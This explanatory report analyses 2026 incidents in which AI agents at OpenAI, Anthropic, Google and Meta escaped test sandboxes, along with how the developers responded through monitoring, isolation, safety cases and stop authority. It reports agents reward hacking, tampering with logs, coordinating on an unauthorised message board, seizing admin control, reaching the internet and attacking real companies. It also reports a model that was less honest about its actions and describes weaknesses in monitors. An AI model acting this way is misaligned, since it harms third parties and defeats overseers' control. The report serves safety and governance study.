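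METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, investigated the agents' behaviour. Their three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to the opening of their report, which beSpacific (2026) reposted. One of the three, Greenblatt (2026), summarises their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had shared a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked across the whole test. They spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting their cheats, and even attempted to tamper with logs.

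OpenAI calls this reward hacking, finding a way to score well without doing the task as intended. Some of the ExploitGym tasks were impossible, so an agent that kept trying could succeed only by cheating.

### Warnings in May, June and July

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for more than six weeks. On 26 May, agents in a training run got onto the internet through the package service. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access.

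On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual activity in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and saw that the agents were using the package service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

The agents' activity then overloaded the service, which went down late on 4 July. The next day responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the weaknesses it had found and reported one of them to the software's developer. It resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and on 8 July agents reached the internet again by a different route.

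The repair in early July is a good example of what Cyert and March described, an organisation searching for a solution close to the symptom. OpenAI fixed the flaws that the agents had used, but the agents could still reach the same kind of service and were good at finding new flaws. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

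The problem went beyond the advice on 27 June, which might suggest retraining the on-call staff. On 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board, or did not grasp what it meant, even though other employees had seen it in May and June. OpenAI says that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents, and that understanding it could take expertise from several specialist teams. In Lawrence and Lorsch's terms, the company seems to have had plenty of differentiation but too little integration.

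OpenAI gives no reason for the on-call staff's advice. They may have underestimated the danger or thought that stopping a research test was not their decision. Training would help in the first case, but the second would require clearer authority. The August report concentrates on technical lessons, and OpenAI was separately reviewing its procedures for responding to such incidents.

### What OpenAI changed

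The table lists the main measures in order. It labels halts separately from repairs, because work can resume after a halt with the same people, procedures and structure.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July (reported) | Placed safety teams under a vice president of research and safety; its head of safety systems was leaving | Structural and personnel, but not a response to the break-in |
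| 20 July | Blocked ExploitGym and cut research agents' network access | Halt and process |
| 23–29 July | Shut down the prototype and related models | Halt |
| By 18 August | Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks | Halt |
| By 18 August | Required stronger isolation and wider monitoring, with a 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious activity | Process, with a structural element |
| 26 August | Announced that it would clarify who may pause work and who approves a restart | Structural, if carried out |
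| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had held back | End of a halt |
| 20 September–1 October | Stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days | Halt |
| 28 September | Cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Decision about one model |
| 28 September | Proposed written safety cases before training runs, with a veto for each senior reviewer | Process and structural |
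| 1 October | Resumed training with the models cut off from the internet | Process |
| 9 November | Announced Control Room, a system for stopping research jobs | Process |
| 18 November | Described a safety review before a model moves to each new stage | Process, and structural if reviewers can refuse |

None of the responses is a personnel fix. OpenAI retrained its models to respect limits, but that counts as a process fix because it changes the technology.

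OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down: the break-in at Hugging Face, and evidence that Astra, the company's next major model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which OpenAI's rules require safeguards during development. The company would therefore have had to do some of this work even without the break-in.

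OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer than the two-week pause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level. By then the company had restarted the large run under new security requirements but was still holding back some smaller experiments.

### Isolation, monitoring and better-behaved models

The new security requirements put untrusted code in separate virtual machines, which restrict its access to the underlying computer, and added a second layer of network controls around those machines. OpenAI wanted to prevent one compromised job or service from giving a model access to the internet. It also began using its own models to attack the research environment to find gaps.

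OpenAI had monitored the work it considered most dangerous, but not every training run or test in which a model used tools. After the break-ins, it required monitoring for all such runs and tests with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to other AI systems, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing used by the monitored models.

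If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, the presumption seems to have been that activity should continue, as staff let the test run although they knew that agents were misusing the network. The new policy reverses that presumption, a change similar to the one NASA's reformers wanted.

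The rule will be hard to follow if false alarms are common. Suppose a company runs 5,000 research jobs a day, the monitor wrongly pages staff about one job in 1,000, and a real escape occurs once a month. Staff would answer about 150 false alarms for each real one. They would reasonably expect the next alarm to be false, and colleagues waiting for their jobs to resume would hope it was.

OpenAI calculates that its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it made this calculation knowing what the agents had done, and after improving its detection of exactly that kind of behaviour. An earlier alarm also helps only if somebody acts on it, and in June nobody stopped the test.

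This kind of monitoring may not keep working. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reported that Astra appears to do less of its thinking in text that researchers can read. A monitor can still examine such a model's actions, but it is less likely to catch a plan before the model acts on it.

OpenAI also tried to make the models less inclined to break out. In tests, it gave them difficult ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment with tempting security targets within reach. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to access those targets in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI also introduced a compulsory test of Astra's behaviour before employees could use the model more widely.

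OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, behaved worse, and the company cancelled its release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision in a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi. She said the model was less honest with users about what it had done, and sometimes went ahead without permission or tried to use outside tools even when this might be unsafe. Good behaviour in one model evidently does not guarantee good behaviour in the next, so OpenAI needs somebody to check each model and act on the result.

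OpenAI cancelled the launch after researchers raised concerns, which is some evidence that their objections can stop a release. The evidence is not very strong, because a safety team will find it harder to stop a model that customers would like. Chief executive Sam Altman described this decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users.

### The second escape

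On 20 September a research model in training exploited a mistake in OpenAI's network settings to gain limited internet access, which it used to contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported. GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of those models, and its cancellation was a separate decision.

The August repairs had mixed results here. OpenAI had redesigned isolation so that a single compromise would not open a route to the internet, but it still failed. Monitoring worked, and The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* relays OpenAI's statement that a monitor detected the incident. In July, the alert that led OpenAI to investigate came 11 days after the agents returned to the internet, and Hugging Face had already announced the attack by then.

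A second escape within ten weeks of the break-in does not prove that the cause was structural. A research network has many settings, and a capable model needs only one that engineers have overlooked to escape. The engineers may not have finished a sound technical repair. Better monitoring also reveals incidents that would previously have gone unnoticed, as better reporting does in hospitals.

The case for a structural cause would be stronger if an engineer had known about the faulty setting but lacked the power to delay training, or if managers had approved a restart before anyone had time to test the new controls. OpenAI restarted its large run 23 days before the second escape. Investigators would have to ask who approved the restarts, what evidence they saw and whether anybody objected.

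OpenAI's later policy shows a gap in the August plan. The plan barred the riskiest jobs from the internet but let some other research work fetch live web pages through a controlled service, case by case. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now thinks it should train its most advanced models with no live internet access at all. Under the hospital hierarchy, removing a connection is a stronger action than guarding it, because engineers have fewer settings to get right.

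OpenAI was late to disclose that its agents had gained access to Medicare, a public health insurance programme. A company may disclose late because it discovered the incident late, which is plausible when researchers are searching through millions of past runs. Better detection would shorten that delay. But a company may also know about an incident and be slow to decide whom to tell. In that case isolation and monitoring do not help, and the company needs a deadline and a person responsible for meeting it. The August plan promised to clarify who decides on notifying affected parties "where appropriate", a phrase that leaves the company a good deal of discretion.

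Other disclosures followed the Hugging Face incident, including one about an Australian government website. In November, California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. These are allegations in a lawsuit, and the number of incidents alone is little evidence of their cause.

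### Safety cases and the power to stop a run

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally, each document would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI describes safety cases as a goal because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that nobody has seen before.

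A safety case by itself is a procedure, and it can become a formality, as the Navy's plans for reducing risk on uncertified ships did. The approval requirement is the structural part of the proposal. Several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the run, as IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* explains. The reviewers would include a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case, and for any incident, in their performance reviews.

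Under this arrangement the head of safety could stop a run even if the other two wanted it to go ahead. The change to performance reviews may matter just as much, because a research manager whose career depends only on producing better models has a reason to treat the safety case as a formality. The change's effect will depend on the size of the incentive, which was small at Boeing.

The guidelines also include written dissents and pre-mortems, in which people imagine that a project has failed and look for the reasons. These might bring out the kind of knowledge that stayed within separate teams in May and June. thezvi would add vetoes for the board and for technical staff, so that one level of management does not hold that power alone. More vetoes would catch more mistakes, but each reviewer might rely on the others to find problems, a weakness that the Columbia board saw in NASA's launch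 reviews.

OpenAI has limited the proposal to reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the proposal does not cover the use of a finished model, inside or outside the company. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during an evaluation, so a safety case covering only the training run might not have addressed it.

In November OpenAI extended the requirement and began enforcing it through software. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central system that registers research jobs. Every job in which a model acts as an agent, including an evaluation, must have an approved safety case. Whenever the job needs output from the model, the software checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a monitor or a member of staff orders a stop, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds.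 If Control Room breaks down, the software refuses all requests.

Researchers constantly rewrite the code for individual jobs, so OpenAI put this check in the software that runs the models, where a research team cannot remove it by changing its own code. The software lock that Australian hospital investigators proposed has the same advantage. But Control Room cannot undo what an agent has already done, and it does nothing about a safety case that managers wrongly approved.

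### Safety teams inside the research division

The head of safety's veto is more useful if that person is free to use it. On 10 July Wired reported that OpenAI's safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, its head of alignment, who would become vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Jain would be his interim replacement and report to Glaese. The reorganisation was not a response to the break-in. OpenAI's agents found login details for Hugging Face accounts that same day, and the company did not connect the attack to its agents until ten days later.

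Chief research officer Mark Chen gave a different reason for the change. In a memo quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety harder to coordinate. He wanted safety staff to be involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models, products and launches.

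The missed warnings support his argument. A safety specialist who worked alongside the people training the models might have realised in May that agents leaving notes for one another was a new kind of danger. NASA's system safety engineers had suffered from the same kind of separation. Integration may also have helped OpenAI with GPT-6.1 Astra, whose problems testers found before its release.

This structure makes safety oversight less independent. Glaese is responsible both for research and for the people who check it, so a head of safety who vetoes a training run delays work that their own superior must answer for. Shorter release cycles worsen this conflict because a two-week delay takes up more of the schedule. The Columbia board objected to similar dual roles at NASA.

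OpenAI could keep its safety staff close to the research and still protect them. NASA protected its engineers with independent funding and a right of appeal. OpenAI's equivalent would be a safety budget that the research division could not cut, and a right for the head of safety to take disagreements to the board. Those protections would matter most when a model was both risky and commercially attractive.

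The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which dealt with the most severe risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this. In July it still had a head of preparedness, hired earlier that year, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, described that month's changes as part of a long series of safety departures and disbanded teams, so outsiders had some reason to expect another.

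Both sides could be partly right if the company had moved the same work to other teams. It would then matter who now assesses severe risks, and whether they can report an unwelcome result without going through the managers who want to release the model.

### The Safety Advisory Group and the board committee

The Safety Advisory Group is one of two bodies above the safety teams. It consists of safety leaders from different parts of OpenAI. It assesses what a model can do and whether the safeguards are adequate, then makes recommendations to the company's leadership. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision, so the group can advise against a release but cannot stop it.

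The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. It oversees safety from outside management. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The board can also reverse decisions by the company's leaders.

These powers mainly concern releases, and the prototype that led the break-in was never going to be released. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before a model with "High" capability is released, but requires them during development only for a model with "Critical" capability. Astra was the first model OpenAI put at the Critical level, in September. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers released models, and covers models used internally only in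 some cases.

The *Preparedness Framework* is also aimed at much larger disasters. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The break-in at Hugging Face did far less harm than this. OpenAI says its wider safety measures also address lesser harms, but an organisation that watches mainly for catastrophes may give too little attention to smaller incidents that show how a catastrophe could begin.

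The policy of 18 November partly closes the gap. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. OpenAI says the advisory group "may" review these decisions and the board committee may oversee them. This wording does not guarantee that either body will see a particular decision, so much depends on who chooses which cases to refer.

The alert of 27 June needed a decision within minutes or hours, sooner than a committee of directors could have made one. Directors would be better suited to approving restarts, because after a halt there is time to examine the evidence, and the managers who want to resume have lost the most from stopping. The August plan included clarifying who approves a return to normal work. If that person also runs the research, OpenAI will have the same conflict of interest as the Navy's Seventh Fleet.

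In November OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Its competitors still affect how long it can wait, however, and no internal committee can remove that pressure. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later said that halting training had put the company at a disadvantage, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they proposed common limits on how capable AI systems may become, which developers could exceed only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman left open who would enforce the limits.

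## Anthropic, Google and Meta: responses to break-ins during testing in 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests, where it found that its models had also attacked outside organisations. Meta and Google later confirmed similar cases. The contractor Irregular had built the test environments in all these cases, and an internet connection that should have been closed was open. Anthropic responded with temporary halts and new procedures, but described no change in who may stop a test. Meta and Google published much less. None of the three could fully repair the fault alone, because it lay in Irregular's systems, which they all used.

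### The incidents

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a mock company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's prompts wrongly told the models that they had no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported three incidents among 141,006 test runs. One model attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Another published a harmful software package, which 15 real computers installed. A third broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

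In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in, which had happened in January. Its first search had missed the relevant records, and staff came across them in August, about seven months after the break-in, while collecting material for METR. The company then ran an automated search over about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

Meta disclosed its case on 5 August. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), one of its models had exploited a weakness in another organisation's service after Irregular inadvertently gave it internet access. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Gemini had entered the systems of three companies in May, but that Google confirmed this only in September, after a report in the Wall Street Journal.

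### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists what the company had done by 31 August. The table gives the main measures and their progress by that date. As with OpenAI, halts are listed separately from repairs.

| Measure | Kind | Position on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in outside hacking tests of unreleased models | Halt | Tests running again under new rules |
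| Brief pause in internal hacking tests | Halt | Tests running again |
| Pause of several weeks in higher-risk training environments | Halt | Most training running again; some environments still paused |
| Software that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person | Process | In use |
| Stronger isolation for high-risk internal tests | Process | In use, with further testing |
| Wider monitoring of agents that staff use | Process | In use |
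| Controls to stop staff from running agents with weaker safeguards by accident | Process | Under construction |
| Required practices for outside testers | Process, with a structural element | In force |
| Move of about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy | Personnel | Began in the spring; most teams had met their targets by early summer |

Anthropic says it moved engineers to security work as part of a company-wide effort that began in early April, more than three months before it knew of any incident. The move was therefore not a response to the break-ins, although ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented it as news. Researchers also moved, and product teams stopped developing most new features. The effort tightened the company's own systems, but Anthropic concedes that it missed evaluations, especially outside ones.

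The new practices for outside testers are the most direct fix. A test should normally run with no internet connection, and the tester should check this before every evaluation. Beforehand, the tester also lets the model try to escape under close supervision and checks that the exercise can be solved, which was not true of some tasks given to OpenAI's agents. Prompts must state what the model may attack. They should also tell the model not to use the internet, rather than say that it has no access, so that the instruction still makes sense if the connection turns out to be open.

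Hospital investigators' standards would rank cutting off the internet as the strongest of these measures and a well-worded prompt, which the model may not follow, among the weakest. Automatic monitoring can end a run without a person watching, but the software has to distinguish an attack on a real company from the attacks that the test requires.

Before July, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation records, after the tests finished. The first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006. A random sample of a tenth of those runs would have had about a 47 per cent chance of including any of the six, and the reviewer could still have missed it. Continuous monitoring is therefore a large improvement on sampling.

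### Whether anyone's authority changed

Anthropic's August account does not name who ordered the pauses or who had to approve each restart, and it describes no new power to refuse a restart. The closest thing to a structural change is the rules for outside testers. An organisation that wants an unreleased model with reduced safeguards must now commit to practices that Anthropic has written, so it has less freedom to design the test.

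Anthropic's managers arguably had enough authority to stop work when they knew of a problem. The company stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day staff found suspicious records, whereas OpenAI had let a test continue in June after responders saw agents misusing the network. In February Anthropic had discarded three days of training after signs that a model was gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month because staff were producing them faster than reviewers could check them. In July managers learned of the problem late, and better monitoring is a suitable fix for that.

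A change of procedure is less certain to be enough for the training environments. During the April freeze Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of them for faults, and it required every repaired environment to be certified again before use. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the automated warnings as false alarms, and faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning, which would be enough if the problem was unclear criteria. If reviewers were under pressure to keep training going, the company would also need to make them independent of the people waiting for the environments, much as NASA took the power to grant waivers away from the shuttle programme.

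Greg Casar (2026), a member of Congress, complained in a letter of 2 September that Anthropic had not fully answered his questions about when staff must escalate an incident to the company's leaders, or when the company must tell the government and those affected. He also asked who, if anyone, had been responsible for reviewing the test environments' network logs, and whether Anthropic would hold back comparable training runs until METR had finished its review.

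Most training had already resumed by then. On 9 September Anthropic announced an agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to records and to employees, who may share confidential information. METR's next major publication on Anthropic, in November, was about the company's use of AI in its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this publication is separate from the investigation of the break-ins. METR does not yet seem to have published the findings of that investigation.

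### A diagnosis that changed

When Anthropic first reported the incidents, it thought they were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a fault in the models' own behaviour. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, and they seemed to have mistaken real companies for part of the exercise. If so, cutting off internet access would solve most of the problem.

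Anthropic revised its account of the break-ins in September, after its researchers had replayed parts of the runs with altered evidence to see whether the models would act differently. Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the harmful package, kept attacking when the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and admitted that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

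Anthropic pointed out in July that its most recent model stopped once it recognised a real target. But when researchers replayed that run from different points, the model usually carried on.

Newer models behave better in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic could not find a single cause in its training. In a separate experiment, it trained a model on 80 environments where cheating was possible. That model tried to break out of simulated tests and attack simulated companies, and it misbehaved more than ordinary models did. This supports the decision to keep faulty environments out of training, but does not show that they caused the break-ins.

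Anthropic found that its live monitors reliably caught this behaviour. However, monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model kept describing the internet as simulated in its reasoning. A company that had repaired only its monitoring could therefore have been falsely reassured about the model it had most reason to worry about.

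Anthropic had resumed outside tests and most training before it published this assessment. That was defensible, because isolation works whatever a model's motives are, and Anthropic thinks the incidents would not have happened if the machines had been offline. But it resumed while its understanding of the cause was still changing and before any outside investigator had reported.

### When Anthropic's own rules require a pause

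Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, also sets rules about when its models have become too dangerous for their safeguards. The policy included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, but version 3.0 dropped it in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

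The argument for the change is that a developer who stops alone may do little except let a less careful one take the lead. Anthropic distinguishes between putting safety before speed inside one company and slowing the whole field. In its August post, it called for a lawful and verifiable way for developers to slow down together, as soon as possible.

Critics thought a commitment was disappearing when it was most likely to be needed. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, headlined its account *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). If a developer has to pause only when it has a significant lead, two level developers can both continue, however worried they are. The rule therefore requires least in a close race, when managers are most tempted to cut corners. It also leaves Anthropic to judge its own lead, and the managers who do so know what they would lose by pausing.

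Anthropic's halts in July and August show that it will still stop some work voluntarily. The halts lasted days or weeks and covered particular tests and training environments, not development as a whole. They are therefore weak evidence of what the company would do if safety required it to fall behind a competitor.

Version 3.0 relies more on publication and review. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, and the company issues Risk Reports on the dangers that remain. For a risk update in April, Anthropic showed the text it had withheld from the public to an internal Stress-Testing Team and to technical staff more broadly, and planned to show it to some outside reviewers. It asked them to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate, which is different from giving them the power to hold back a model.

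Anthropic's August Risk Report covered the period up to 15 July, just before the company discovered the break-ins. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic also disclosed in the report that for eleven months it had not run its biological-weapons filters on contractors' chats with its models. As in Irregular's tests, a safeguard on ordinary use did not cover work with outsiders.

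For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but made no redactions. The reviewers for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had much more access. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outside reviewers can make Anthropic's decisions harder to defend by publishing such disagreements, but Anthropic still makes the decisions.

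### What Google and Meta changed

According to Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said that Google had made sure the three companies knew what had happened and had worked with its contractor on changes to the contractor's testing. Google does not seem to have published its own technical account or announced any halt, new monitoring or change of authority inside the company.

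ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google also saw no need to announce the incidents, because its safety checks had worked as intended. Gemini stopped in all three cases once it identified the companies as real, which is better than carrying on, but by then it had already entered their systems. Anthropic's replays suggest that a model that stops once may not stop if the same situation arises again. Google could check this by running similar tests on Gemini, but no results appear to be public.

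Meta announced an investigation but said little about repairs. It stressed that its model had not escaped from a secure environment or carried out a sophisticated attack. That makes the incident less alarming as evidence of the model's abilities, but it does not explain why nobody noticed the open connection. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to the company to ask about containment, monitoring and how Meta authorises tests with reduced safeguards. The question about authorisation concerns structure, and Meta does not seem to have answered it publicly.

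Companies that publish less may have done more in private, but outsiders cannot tell, and other developers cannot learn from unpublished fixes.

### A fault between companies

Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with its contractor. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, since real attackers use the internet. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that the company had corrected this the same day (EconoTimes, *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, 2026).

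If an engineer at Irregular overlooked a setting, a check before each test is the right response. But if each company thought the other was responsible for the connection, both could follow their own checklists and still leave it open. They would need to agree on who checks the connection and who can refuse to start the test. Irregular plans a clearer process for documenting each test's setup and assumptions with its customers, which suggests that responsibility was at least partly unclear. Lawrence and Lorsch studied integration between departments, which have a common superior who can settle such a question, whereas a developer and its contractor have only their contract.

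The same contractor worked for competing developers. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) describes Irregular as a startup that top AI developers trusted to test their most advanced systems. OpenAI was also a customer, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes its account of a test in which the fictional target's name matched a real web address, as in one of Anthropic's cases. A mistake by Irregular could therefore affect all four developers, and a fix made by one would not protect the other three.

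OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic's search, and on 27 July Anthropic told Irregular what it had found. Irregular says it informed all the affected developers in late July. Google's incidents had happened in May, so for two months a warning from one customer could have protected the others.

If each of four customers has a 10 per cent chance of discovering a shared fault in any month, a customer working alone will take ten months on average to find it. If all four search independently and share what they find, the average wait falls to about three months, because the chance that at least one of them discovers the fault in a given month is 34 per cent. Competitors have reasons not to disclose their models' failures, so they may share them only if a contract or an outside body requires it.

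Irregular's account shows how hard it can be for customers and outsiders to judge a contractor's repair. The company disabled the affected test, promised more manual review and better monitoring, and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions. It traced the publicly disclosed incidents to a single test scenario and denied that they were materially separate. But Anthropic reported that its first three incidents each involved a different fictional scenario. The computer scientist Alan Woodward said in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared cause does not make several incidents into one. He also objected that Irregular gave no dates, named nobody responsible for the repairs and offered no criteria for outsiders to check them.

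Irregular has a fair point that the work is difficult. It typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, and the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. Ordinary security software is little help because it also flags the legitimate attacks. But if short deadlines left too little time to check the setup, the developers who set or accepted them share responsibility, and more monitoring at Irregular would not change the deadlines.

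SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that testing contracts should also cover the contractor's test environment, so that a customer can find out months later whether a faulty configuration affected its tests. These contracts usually define the targets and permitted methods but assume that the environment works as described. The contractor would need to record which version and settings it used each time. Irregular's customers would then rely less on the company's own account, although each would still learn only about its own tests.

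Anthropic's rules for outside testers also apply to every organisation that tests the company's unreleased models with reduced safeguards, including contractors other than Irregular. Other developers would benefit if a contractor adopted the same practices for all its customers, but Anthropic cannot require that. If developers used several contractors, a mistake by one could affect fewer developers, but there would be more organisations that could make mistakes.

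The incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was different because the institute had deliberately given agents internet access. Some used it to act against real people outside their task. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and committed to three changes before restarting them: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and a review of how it designs tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reported that AISI had made these changes and could resume most of its evaluations. Because AISI had announced its conditions beforehand, outsiders could compare them with what it did, which is harder with Irregular's promises.

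On 16 October, US agencies issued voluntary guidance on authority and communication between companies. Developers should start or resume a training run or evaluation only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, and should bring in independent auditors, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies also ask developers to report incidents and near misses to them. An agency that received such reports could warn a contractor's other customers without waiting for the contractor. But a developer may decline to report, and the senior leaders who approve a restart are usually also responsible for the company's schedule.

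## Auditors, evaluators and board committees for AI developers

After the break-ins of 2026, AI developers mostly repaired their own procedures and decided for themselves when it was safe to resume. Critics, lawmakers and some of the developers' leaders wanted somebody else to check, and they proposed three kinds of checker. An auditor visits periodically to test whether a company follows stated rules. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the company with continuing access to its models and staff. A board committee is a group of directors who receive safety reports and can question management.

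Adding auditors, evaluators or board committees is a structural change. But under the measures adopted so far, the developer chooses its own outside auditor or evaluator, who cannot stop a training run or a release. An experiment with polluting factories in India suggests that letting a company choose its own auditor can make an audit almost worthless.

### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). The evaluators would verify that Anthropic followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess finished models and the processes used to train them. Amodei also called on governments to require other leading developers to do the same.

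Amodei wanted developers to agree to slow down together, and thought evaluators could verify that they kept to the agreement. A company that slows down needs to know that its competitors have too, and their assurances are weak evidence. He wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, that embedded evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company did what it claimed.

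OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on X that his company would adopt the idea too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. OpenAI then reached an agreement with four outside organisations in November.

Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that a team from METR had begun work. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They may not see customer data or legally privileged material, and they normally may not see the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture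 because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but tries to share such details when they matter.

METR may publish its findings about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, and the company cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to redact information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it does not reveal what they covered.

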